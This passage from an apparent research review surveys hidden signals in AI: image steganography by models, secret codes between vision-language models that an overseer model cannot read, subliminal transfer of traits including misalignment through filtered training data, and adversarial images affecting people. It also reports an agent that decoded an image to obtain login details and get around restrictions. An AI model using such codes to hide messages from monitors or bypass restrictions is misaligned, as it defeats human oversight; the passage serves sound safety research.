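Kezin and colleagues do not present their result as an immediate danger, according to Clubic. A model that decodes a picture by writing programs to measure its stars leaves an obvious trace, so anyone monitoring its tool use can see the decoding. The researchers found the messages hard to spot by eye, however, and regard the experiment as a possible precursor to more serious steganography in images. Monitoring tool use is a safeguard only at the receiving end, and it would weaken if a future model could measure a picture accurately without running a program.

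### Faint signals and signals in plain view

CycleGAN's pattern was too faint to see. Everything in Fable's best-known drawing, a lake under a night sky, is clearly visible, but a viewer has no reason to suspect that the height of each star matters.

The two kinds of signal differ greatly in how much they can carry. The lake scene has 40 stars, one for each character of its message. If each character is one of 26 letters or a space, the stars carry at most

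40 × log₂ 27 ≈ 190 bits.

A code made of visible objects suits a short instruction or a password, but it could not hold the dots on every roof in an aerial photograph. Overwriting the last binary digits of a 1024 by 1024 colour image can store more than 16,000 times as much as such a code.

Visible codes, however, are hard to destroy. Noise of 3 levels ruined G's reconstruction but would not move a star. In the October experiment, some of Fable's drawings stored the message in exact colour values. Clubic reports that most messages encoded by colour were lost after a screenshot, while those encoded by height were generally still readable. A screenshot can shift a colour by a few levels without anyone noticing, and a code that depends on exact levels then fails in the same way as F's maps.

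An overseer therefore cannot rely on a single inspection method. Contrast enhancement exposed the texture in the maps, but it would only brighten the stars in the lake scene. Measuring objects' positions would reveal the message in the stars but not the texture in the maps.

### Private vocabularies for describing images

Two models that look at the same pictures can also develop words that outsiders do not understand. The signal is then hidden in the description, and the shared pictures give the words their meaning. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a *referential game*. A sender sees up to ten images and describes one. A receiver sees the same images in a different order and must pick the one described. The main experiments used ten images, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.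 The game measures how well a description lets the receiver identify the image, even if no person can understand it.

Carmeli and colleagues used three sets of images: real and invented flags, everyday photographs, and computer-generated scenes of simple solids such as cubes and cylinders. They tested four vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each score is an average over 300 rounds.

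In the simplest version, the sender described the image in ordinary language. When limited to one word, some models invented words without being asked. GPT-4o did so in 46% of its descriptions of flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for solids, but almost never did so when it could use two words. Qwen2-VL never invented a word. Some of the new words, such as "Surfdog", are easy for a person to guess, but others, such as "Varok", are not.

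An invented word is a signal only if the receiver can use it. A third model, Pixtral, invented words in more than half of its one-word descriptions, but its receiver did little better than guess, so those words conveyed almost nothing. GPT-4o's words did convey something. Its receiver picked the right flag 78% of the time, so it must have been right on at least 52% of the invented words, even if it was right on every existing word. For the solids, the same reasoning gives at least 22%. The receiver may still not have understood words like "Varok", because its successes with invented words may have come from the readable ones.

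In another version, Carmeli and colleagues told the sender to invent a compact language for the images. With GPT-4o as both sender and receiver, the receiver chose the right flag 89% of the time from descriptions only ten characters long, compared with 79% for ordinary language of the same length. The typical vocabulary had about ten entries, roughly one for each picture. The instruction did not mention secrecy, but a receiver that had not been told about the new language still scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on solids.

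The third version did require secrecy, so the sender had to devise a code that the receiver could understand but an uninformed overseer could not. The receiver either got the sender's list of words or had to make up its own list from the same images and use it to interpret the sender's description. The overseer, a model of the same type as the receiver, read the description as if it were ordinary language. The table shows how often the receiver and the overseer each picked the right image when GPT-4o was the sender.

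| Receiver | Images | Has the sender's list | Makes its own list | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Solids | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | Flags | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | Photographs | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL | Solids | 70% | 20% | 18% |

The highest scores depend on the list, which serves as the key to the code. To use such a code under supervision, two models would first have to get the list past the overseer. The scores for receivers that made their own lists are therefore more relevant to oversight, because only the description passes between the models.

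Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can arrive at compatible codes independently. The results for photographs and solids support this conclusion. A GPT-4o receiver with its own list did 12 points better than the GPT-4o overseer on photographs and 31 points better on solids, while Qwen2-VL gained only 2 points on each. The results for flags are less clear, because Qwen2-VL gained 16 points, almost as much as GPT-4o's 18, although it was reading another model's code. Merely knowing that the description was in code may have helped both models.

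With Pixtral as both sender and receiver, the receiver made its own list and found the right photograph 71% of the time, compared with 12% for a Pixtral overseer. This gap is one of the largest in the study but also one of the least informative. It doesn't show that the code was hard to follow, because Pixtral scored only between 12% and 17% when it had to identify photographs from its own descriptions in plain English.

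GPT-4o is a better test because it identified nearly every flag from a plain description. As an overseer it scored 53%, so it recovered about half of the secret language's useful content. The receiver gained 88 points over guessing and the overseer gained 43, which gives a normalised value of 1 − 43/88, or 0.51, for the steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues defined.

Fifteen people did worse than GPT-4o at matching its descriptions to invented flags without knowing its languages. They chose correctly 85% of the time from plain English, 43% from the compact language and 31% from the secret one, while a GPT-4o receiver that also didn't know the languages scored 97%, 71% and 53%. An informed receiver scored 98% with the secret language, which gives a normalised gap of about 0.76 between it and the human participants. Part of that gap is ordinary skill at the game, since GPT-4o was already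 12 points ahead of the participants in plain English. Its lead grew to 22 points with the secret language and 28 with the compact one, but the compact descriptions had only one word where the others had up to five, so the participants also had less to work with.

A game with ten pictures is an easy setting for a private code, because a few distinctions are enough to single out any picture. Carmeli and colleagues did not train the models to play, and they note that more consistent languages might appear with training.

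### Ability and inclination

Fable's drawings and GPT-4o's secret language show that the models can conceal information when researchers ask them to, but they are little evidence of how often a model would do so unasked. Testing that requires an experiment without the request. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* describes such a design for text. It tests models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results, both with an instruction to hide content and in realistic situations where hidden reasoning is likely but unprompted. A similar test for pictures could give a model an illustration task in which a private note to another model would be useful, without mentioning hiding, and then measure the objects in everything it drew.

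One incident from the summer of 2026 comes closer to showing what agents are inclined to do. Clubic reports that during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, an OpenAI agent turned a server's reply into an image and then decoded the image to obtain login details for online storage. Dellinger writes that the agents used such techniques to get around restrictions on what they could do. The incident suggests that agents may use images to get around technical barriers, but neither account describes an innocent-looking picture meant to deceive a viewer.

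The one-word descriptions show another way opaque signals can arise without anyone requesting them. GPT-4o invented words because it was limited to one word, and it went back to English when allowed two. The experimenters set this limit and could remove it. Developers who penalize a model for every word it writes to other models might create the same pressure without thinking of it as a secrecy issue.

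CycleGAN is the purest case of this kind, because its networks F and G had no instructions to follow or disobey. A test for an intention to hide something would have found none. The risk was visible in the scoring rule before training began, because the rule rewarded F for passing on every detail of a photograph and penalised it for drawing anything that did not look like a map.

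## Experiments on traits passed through training data

In subliminal learning, the student acquires the teacher's trait even though, unlike in CycleGAN, nothing rewards the teacher for passing information on. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and published the study in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

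These experiments involve *distillation*, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper models and to pass skills from one model to another. They often filter the teacher's outputs first, assuming that a student cannot learn an unwanted behavior from data that shows no sign of it.

### From a love of owls to a list of numbers

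Cloud and colleagues started with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. To make a teacher, they told the model in a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers, which it did with answers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They kept 10,000 of the 30,000 answers.

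The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano that was never given the system prompt. Cloud and colleagues *fine-tuned* it on the 10,000 answers, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further on them. Before fine-tuning, the student named the owl in 12% of its answers to questions such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and afterwards in more than 60%. Tests with four other animals and five trees produced shifts in the same direction.

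Training on numbers does not by itself make a model favour owls. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt showed no comparable shift, and students whose teachers had other favourites chose owls as often as before or less often. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the effect shrank sharply, which means that much of the signal lies in their order.

"Fond" here means how often a model names an animal. The shift was weaker when the researchers asked for a story or a multiple-choice answer, and a few student models showed no shift towards their teacher on those tests.

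The system prompt told the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, which comes close to asking it to hide that preference in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had acquired their favourite animal through fine-tuning and had no system prompt, and the students still picked up the preference.

### Misalignment in numbers and in correct arithmetic

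The next experiment tested a harmful trait instead of a preference for owls. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write code with security holes also starts giving hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained the larger GPT-4.1 this way to serve as the teacher, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained any of 34 numbers with grim associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder).

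A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, as judged by another language model, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1. One control teacher was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it for teaching purposes. Another was trained on secure code. Neither became misaligned, and their students gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The effect therefore required a misaligned teacher, not just one trained on insecure code.

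The 10% figure may overstate what a user would see in conversation. Cloud and colleagues included in each question a request for a list of about nine words, one per line, because they found that questions resembling the training data produced larger effects.

The researchers also tested data closer to what developers use. Teacher models that preferred owls wrote short Python programs, and the researchers removed any that contained the word "owl" or in which GPT-4.1 detected even a subtle reference to owls. Students trained on the remaining programs still shifted toward preferring owls. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems about subjects such as bakeries and car parks. The researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and that GPT-4.1 rated as showing no sign of misalignment, which removed 56% of them. Students trained on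 the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of these answers recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity.

The mathematics result matters most in practice, because developers routinely have a model attempt many problems and then train on the attempts that succeeded. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their prompts were much simpler than those in real development.

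### What inspection missed

Cloud and colleagues read the most frequent outputs themselves to check whether the filters had missed any faint hints of the traits, and found none. They also asked a language model to identify the trait behind each dataset, and it did no better than chance.

The researchers also put the training examples, up to the entire dataset, into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt and asked for its favourite animal. Its answers did not move towards the teacher's, although the model had acquired the teacher's preference when trained on the same data.

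Failing to find clues in a text is limited evidence that it has none, since the judge may be unable to detect them. GPT-4.1's ratings barely separated the misaligned teacher's mathematics from an aligned teacher's, which could mean either that the text held no clues or that GPT-4.1 was poor at spotting them.

Changing the student model gives better evidence on whether the numbers contain meaningful hints. Such a hint, for example a number associated with owls, should work on any model that knows the association. Cloud and colleagues trained four OpenAI models on one another's numbers, using only animals for which each model could pass a preference to a copy of itself. Students reliably took on the preference when they shared the teacher's *base model*, the model from which both started. Pairs of different models did not reliably transfer it, except GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started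 from the same weights. The preference also did not transfer reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

A post from November 2025, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, qualifies this rule. Its data came from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which wrote short answers to everyday requests while favouring a target such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. About a hundred filters for each target removed most explicit and implicit references, but models from other families still came to favour the target after training on the remaining data. Ordinary sentences can carry far more meaning than lists of numbers, and the experimenters had asked for the sentiment, so these students may have learned from a tone or choice of theme that the filters missed. For data without such content, a shared base model still seems to matter. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*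 (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

### Why imitation carries the trait

The shared starting point suggests an explanation in terms of the models' parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set it out as a question of distance. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. Acquiring the trait moved the teacher by an amount ε in a direction Δ, where Δ has length 1, so the teacher is now at θ₀ + εΔ. (In this derivation ε is the size of the teacher's shift, not a perturbation budget.)

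Training on the teacher's data moves the student from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ. The squared distance between them was ε² before the training. Afterwards it is

|δ − εΔ|² = |δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ) + ε²,

so it has changed by

|δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ).

The overlap δ·Δ equals the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if the student moved exactly in the teacher's direction and 0 if it moved at right angles to that direction. The first term, |δ|², is the distance that any movement adds. The second is what the student gains by moving partly in the teacher's direction.

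Take ε = 1 and |δ| = 0.1. With a cosine of 0.2, the change is

0.01 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.03,

and the student ends up closer to the teacher. With a cosine of 0.02, it is

0.01 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = +0.006,

and the student ends up further away, because most of its movement went elsewhere. The dividing line is a cosine of |δ|/2ε, here 0.05. A shorter step lowers that line. With |δ| = 0.01 it falls to 0.005, and a cosine of 0.02 now brings the student closer. Any positive overlap is enough if the step is small.

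A positive overlap needs a cause, however. Hatami and colleagues adjusted about 15 million parameters in one experiment. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 in magnitude, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

Imitation supplies the cause. Consider a single output of the network for a single training input, and let g be the gradient of that output, taken here over the parameters and not over pixel values. The teacher's shift has altered its output by about ε(g·Δ). A student trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's moves along g, in proportion to that difference:

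δ = αε(g·Δ)g,

where α is the step size. Its overlap with the teacher's direction is then

δ·Δ = αε(g·Δ)².

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's direction, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's shift did not change that output.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. If teacher and student share their starting parameters and the teacher took one small training step, then one small step of imitation also improves the student on whatever objective the teacher was trained for. The only exception is when the overlap is exactly zero. The proof also explains why a different starting point spoils the effect. The student's step then mostly reflects the many differences between the two original models, which are unrelated to owls.

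The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step but not how far the student will go. Real students take thousands of steps and learn from sampled numbers rather than the teacher's full probabilities, and the filters remove some of the teacher's outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether a visible trait survives under these conditions.

The effect can be strong when conditions are close to ideal, as Cloud and colleagues showed with a very small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had the usual ten outputs, one for each digit, plus fifty extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the first ten. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's fifty extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise digits with high accuracy, though its training included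 no digit images or labels.

As expected, a student with different starting weights did not learn the teacher's ability. Such a student did learn some of the ability if the researchers first trained it to imitate the teacher's original, untrained state. With only three extra outputs, accuracy levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's architecture made little difference. Cloud and colleagues point out that companies often train one model to imitate another, and that this could make two models similar enough for subliminal learning even if they were built separately.

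### From numbers to pictures

Two studies from November 2026 extended the effect to models that handle images. Hatami and colleagues needed a visual task with more than one right answer, so that two teachers could both solve it and still answer differently. They drew pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. The model had to count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range set by the count. For four shapes, any eight numbers from 25 to 49 were correct.

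The researchers fine-tuned one teacher to choose a particular animal, such as the panda, when picking between two photographs. A control teacher saw the same pairs but learned to choose the panda only half the time. Both teachers then did the counting task, and the researchers kept 8,000 pictures for which both gave valid answers. Two students, each starting from the original model, learned from these pictures, and the only difference was which teacher's answers each student saw.

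The test showed each student six animals and asked a question such as "Which image would you keep?" With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time and the other student 40.4%. This difference of 9.9 percentage points was the largest among 48 combinations of model, animal and method of choosing the numbers. In that case, the teachers always wrote the most probable valid number. When they sampled numbers according to their probabilities instead, the panda effect fell to 1.6 points, although the lion still gained 5.3.

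The panda effect grew with the amount of data, from 3.2 points with 512 pictures to 9.9 with 8,000. More pictures also meant more training steps, so the comparison does not separate their effects, and in some other settings extra data did not strengthen the effect. Preferences for facial features such as beards or headwear passed less strongly, with differences of 1.3 to 3.5 points, some too small to distinguish from zero.

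The students picked up more than the choice of animal. Hatami and colleagues asked them to explain their choices, removed the animals' names and compared the wording with the teacher's. The panda student's explanations shared more words with the teacher's than the control student's did, even when all three models had chosen the same picture. We would expect this from the derivation, because a shift in the parameters can affect any output, including ones nobody thought to test.

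In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments from text to pictures. Their students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 100,000 lists of numbers and no images. Qwen3-VL-8B also serves as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. The encoder turns the description into the internal signals that guide the drawing. The researchers replaced the encoder with a student and left the rest of the program unchanged.

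The program now drew the student's animal more often. With a cat student as the encoder, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." With an owl student, the share showing an owl rose by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night." Both figures have wide margins of error, and the range for the cat figure is 3.7 to 14.6 points.

Colours and art styles did not appear in the output, even though the students had internally shifted towards them. Amjith and colleagues traced the difference to the way the program uses its encoder. Training added nearly the same small change to every word of a description in the students. Such a change can alter which animal appears, but the colour of a dress depends almost entirely on the signal at the word "dress". A model can therefore have a trait that does not show in the output being checked.

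Another experiment used teachers instructed to hate cats to test what had passed to the students. Students of these teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). These students had picked up the topic of cats but not the teachers' dislike of them. The result was different for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-hating teachers named as their favourite in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers.

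*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model often becomes more likely to give an answer related to the teacher's trait, so a test that counts only exact matches can miss an effect.

### Is it an artifact of one training method?

Cloud and colleagues obtained their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. On Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download, they found large effects for a few animals, such as the cat and the penguin, and weak or negative effects for most others. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect on such models depends on a quirk of LoRA, the usual training method.

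*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shorter dimension is called the *rank*. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

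Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per dataset at ranks from 1 to 512. The effect typically rose with rank and then fell, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. The original model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training, that rate peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512.

The system prompt mattered even more than the rank. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students with this prompt or with one that used "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" instead, then tested them with the same prompt or a different one. The table shows how often students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolf.

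| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | Empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

An empty prompt removed most of the effect at rank 32. Using the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing raised the wolf's rate to almost 98% but left the owl's near its original 1.3%. Nief and colleagues also located the effect inside the model. For the cat and the eagle, most of the effect remained when the LoRA correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and it largely vanished when the correction was active everywhere except at that word. The students had learned to favour an animal in response to whatever text had accompanied the numbers.

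Feng (2026) replied in July on the forum LessWrong with *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. Using the same Qwen model, Feng first reproduced the rise and fall. Nief and colleagues had used one *learning rate*, the setting that controls the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps with their form of LoRA. Once Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the trait passed on reliably at low ranks.

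High LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning still failed to transmit a preference with 10,000 examples, whatever the learning rate. With 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank transmitted a preference for owls or dogs, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew towards a million examples. Feng had another model check that the student models still wrote coherent English, so the result does not come from broken models repeating one word.

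Repeating the same examples worked less well than adding new ones. Training on 10,000 lists forty times (400,000 presentations) had less effect than training on 25,800 different lists twice. One possible reason is that the signal lies in the few rare places where a teacher with a different favourite would have chosen a different next number. New lists add more of these places, which repeating old lists cannot do.

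Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also obtained the effect under full fine-tuning, with only 10,000 examples. They made their teachers by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal signals while it wrote, which gave a stronger signal than a system prompt. The method worked on Llama and Phi models that had seemed resistant. It also raised the probability of whole sentences such as "AI is superior to humans", though that probability remained low. A topic that passed strongly in one run could still fail in another.

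The claim that full fine-tuning prevents subliminal learning is therefore wrong. Feng's experiments do not challenge the finding about prompts, because they varied the rank, the learning rate and the amount of data but not the system prompt. That finding also fits what Cloud and colleagues saw when they made their test questions resemble the training data. A trait that appears only with the right cue is a weaker channel in one respect, but harder to find, because a tester who uses a different prompt may not see it.

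Differences in training may also explain why laboratories report conflicting results for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that students built from that model named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. They used three times as many examples and searched for the best training settings, so a negative result from a single training setup is weak evidence that a model is immune.

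Sampling answers can also miss a trait that has begun to form. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never said "cat" for the first thousand steps, and then the rate seemed to jump. The word's probability had been rising smoothly from the start, but it had stayed below the minimum at which the sampling procedure could pick it.

### Noise that strengthens the signal

If the numbers contained some faint meaning, it would have to come from associations the model learned from human text. For example, a teacher model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Alternatively, a liking for cats could alter the model's choice of numbers through accidental, meaningless connections among its weights.

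In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe tested the two possibilities by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, as much as the models could take while still following instructions. They used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on learned associations, because it blurs them, but strengthen one that depends on accidental connections, because it creates more of them and the teacher and student share them all. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

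This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry the signal. Hadley and Gultepe caution that it does not prove that such structure carries most of the signal in an undamaged model, and they tried only one version of the test on a small set of animals. Their account does explain why an outsider cannot read the signal in the numbers. The link between "cat" and a slightly unusual run of digits exists only in one set of weights, much as the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues measured in image classifiers exist only in one network.

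The evidence on whether rewording removes the signal is more mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, as one would expect if it lay in accidental details. However, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a trait survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text whose content contradicted it. Natural language may carry traits in more than one way, and results from lists of numbers may not predict what happens in prose.

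### A signal that no reader sees

The perceptual gap here is statistical. A reviewer could read every digit of all 10,000 lists with perfect attention and learn nothing about owls. The most similar experiment, by Ilyas and colleagues, used relabelled photographs, and Morgulis and Hewitt call it the clearest precursor of subliminal learning. However, networks of several designs could learn from those photographs, whereas the numbers from a teacher model that loves owls contain no information about owls that an unrelated model could use.

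The student, GPT-4.1 nano, did not acquire the preference from reading the lists in its prompt either. It did so only when training on them changed its weights. The gap is between what a model learns from a dataset in training and what any reader, human or machine, notices in it. An overseer who used a second copy of the student to read the data, as what Anwar and colleagues call a trusted Sentinel, would therefore learn no more than a person would.

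In subliminal learning, the shared starting weights serve the same function as the prisoners' key, but nobody has to plan or want to hide anything. In the arithmetic experiment, the misaligned teacher was not told to pass anything on, and the researchers tried to remove every trace of its character from the data. A developer could repeat this result by accident by training a new model on correct solutions from an older one with an undiscovered flaw. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may have to trace where models and training data came from, since inspecting the text may not reveal the problem.

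## Experiments on people: small perturbations and small biases

The pattern that makes a classifier label a vase "cat" might also influence people, even though they overlook it. A perturbation made for one network can also fool others that have learned similar features, and human vision may rely on some of those features too. If so, an image altered to fool a machine could also sway the person checking the machine's output.

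Asking people what an altered picture shows is a poor way to test whether the alteration influences them. If the picture is of a vase, they answer "a vase", because the vase is much easier to see than the added speckle. Researchers have instead looked for situations in which people can rely less on the picture's main content.

### A glimpse of a photograph

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns to interrupt the brain's processing of the image. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify it. People make mistakes after such a short look even when the photographs are unaltered,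 so a small extra influence may be detectable.

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so the researchers made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once and hoped they would also fool people. They added a blurring step to each network to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only at the centre of its view. At ε = 32, the perturbations were noticeable on the screen but too small to make a cat look like a dog to anyone who had time to look.

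Any added speckle might make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This kept the amount of speckle the same but broke its alignment with the picture. In tests on two networks that had not been used to make the images, the upright perturbations fooled the networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed their answers in at most 1.5% of cases.

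The effect on people was much weaker. Many participants saw more than one group of photographs, which gave 91 comparisons. In 69 of them, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the unaltered photograph. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one in 61, where about 45 would be expected if the alignment made no difference to people.

The upright perturbation might have caused errors just by covering something important, such as the outline of a cat's ears. To test whether it could also steer a choice, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". With ε raised to 40, participants chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time in all three groups of photographs. The bias was clear in their quickest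 answers but too small to detect in their slowest.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess a network's labels when given as much time as they wanted. Most of their experiments did not use altered photographs of familiar things. One set of images consisted of 48 computer-generated patterns that a network had confidently labeled, such as a round golden blob it called a bagel. Participants saw each pattern with the network's label and one taken at random from another pattern, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, when chance was 50%.

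When participants had all 48 labels to choose from, 88% matched the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the researchers did not mention a machine and just asked "What is this?" Further experiments with static-like images, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and textured 3D objects gave similar results.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement between people and the network. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the network about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that standard, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched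 the network on about 10% of the patterns, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer choices. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, a "volcano", which is easy to pick when the other three labels are random. Another group was given the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing curve. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, where guessing gives 25%. Each group had 100 people. The network had picked its label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 options that included all these alternatives.

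The choice of images mattered just as much. Each label had five patterns that the network classified with equal confidence. People agreed with the network far above chance on the pattern that had been judged most like its label, and below chance on the one judged least like it. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images, and people did not agree with the network above chance on any of them.

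A separate test used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternatives were similar-looking, people picked the networks' label less often than chance. The networks' agreement should have made people more likely to pick that label, if the features that lead many networks to a label also influence human vision.

Choosing the alternatives for their resemblance makes the test hard, but people would still easily label a real photograph of a volcano correctly. The result suggests that people saw an orange curve in the pattern, not a volcano, and used it to rule out labels that did not fit.

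We can learn little about hidden signals from either paper, because the participants were studying visible patterns and trying to make sense of them. The task tests whether a person can interpret a pattern, so failure does not rule out an effect from a pattern the person ignores. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda image. The 2018 experiment used natural photographs and a good control, but the perturbations were conspicuous and participants only glimpsed each picture. Dujmović and colleagues accept that it found a real influence but describe it as small, with accuracy falling by less than 10%.

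### Nearly identical pairs with no time limit

The 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to ordinary viewing. It reports five experiments, but the first is a new analysis of the 2018 brief-viewing test, so it is not an independent replication. The new analysis does give a clearer effect size. Upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with inverted ones. *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by the spread of the data, was 0.66. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

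Veerabadran and colleagues saw several weaknesses in that test. Participants had only two buttons and could not report seeing a third thing, so an error does not prove that the cat looked like a dog. A perturbation of ε = 32 is also larger than attacks on networks usually need, and it may hide details that the inverted version leaves visible. When 50 other people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation, 13.5% against 8.9%. Since more time did not remove the difference, hidden detail may explain part of the original result.

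The next three experiments removed the time limit and reduced ε to 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants recruited online saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Each person made 96 of these choices, plus eight with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention. Both copies showed the same thing, so participants could not choose between them by identifying it.

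The table shows an example image pair from each experiment and the average bias, given as a 95% confidence interval across all four values of ε. The bias is the percentage of the time that people chose the image the networks favoured, minus 50%.

| First copy | Second copy | Participants | Average bias | Cohen's d at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, perturbed to be more cat-like | Same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
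| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Asking people which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat avoids the obscured-detail problem, because they are not trying to identify the animal. However, a perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like to a network may just sharpen the picture, and people may prefer the sharper picture.

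The mirrored version addresses that explanation. Both copies contain the same perturbation, with the same strength and texture, so neither has more added detail. The original perturbation could still be easier to see because it lines up with the photograph. A separate test found that copies with the original perturbation did look more distorted, but that the distortion did not explain people's choices.

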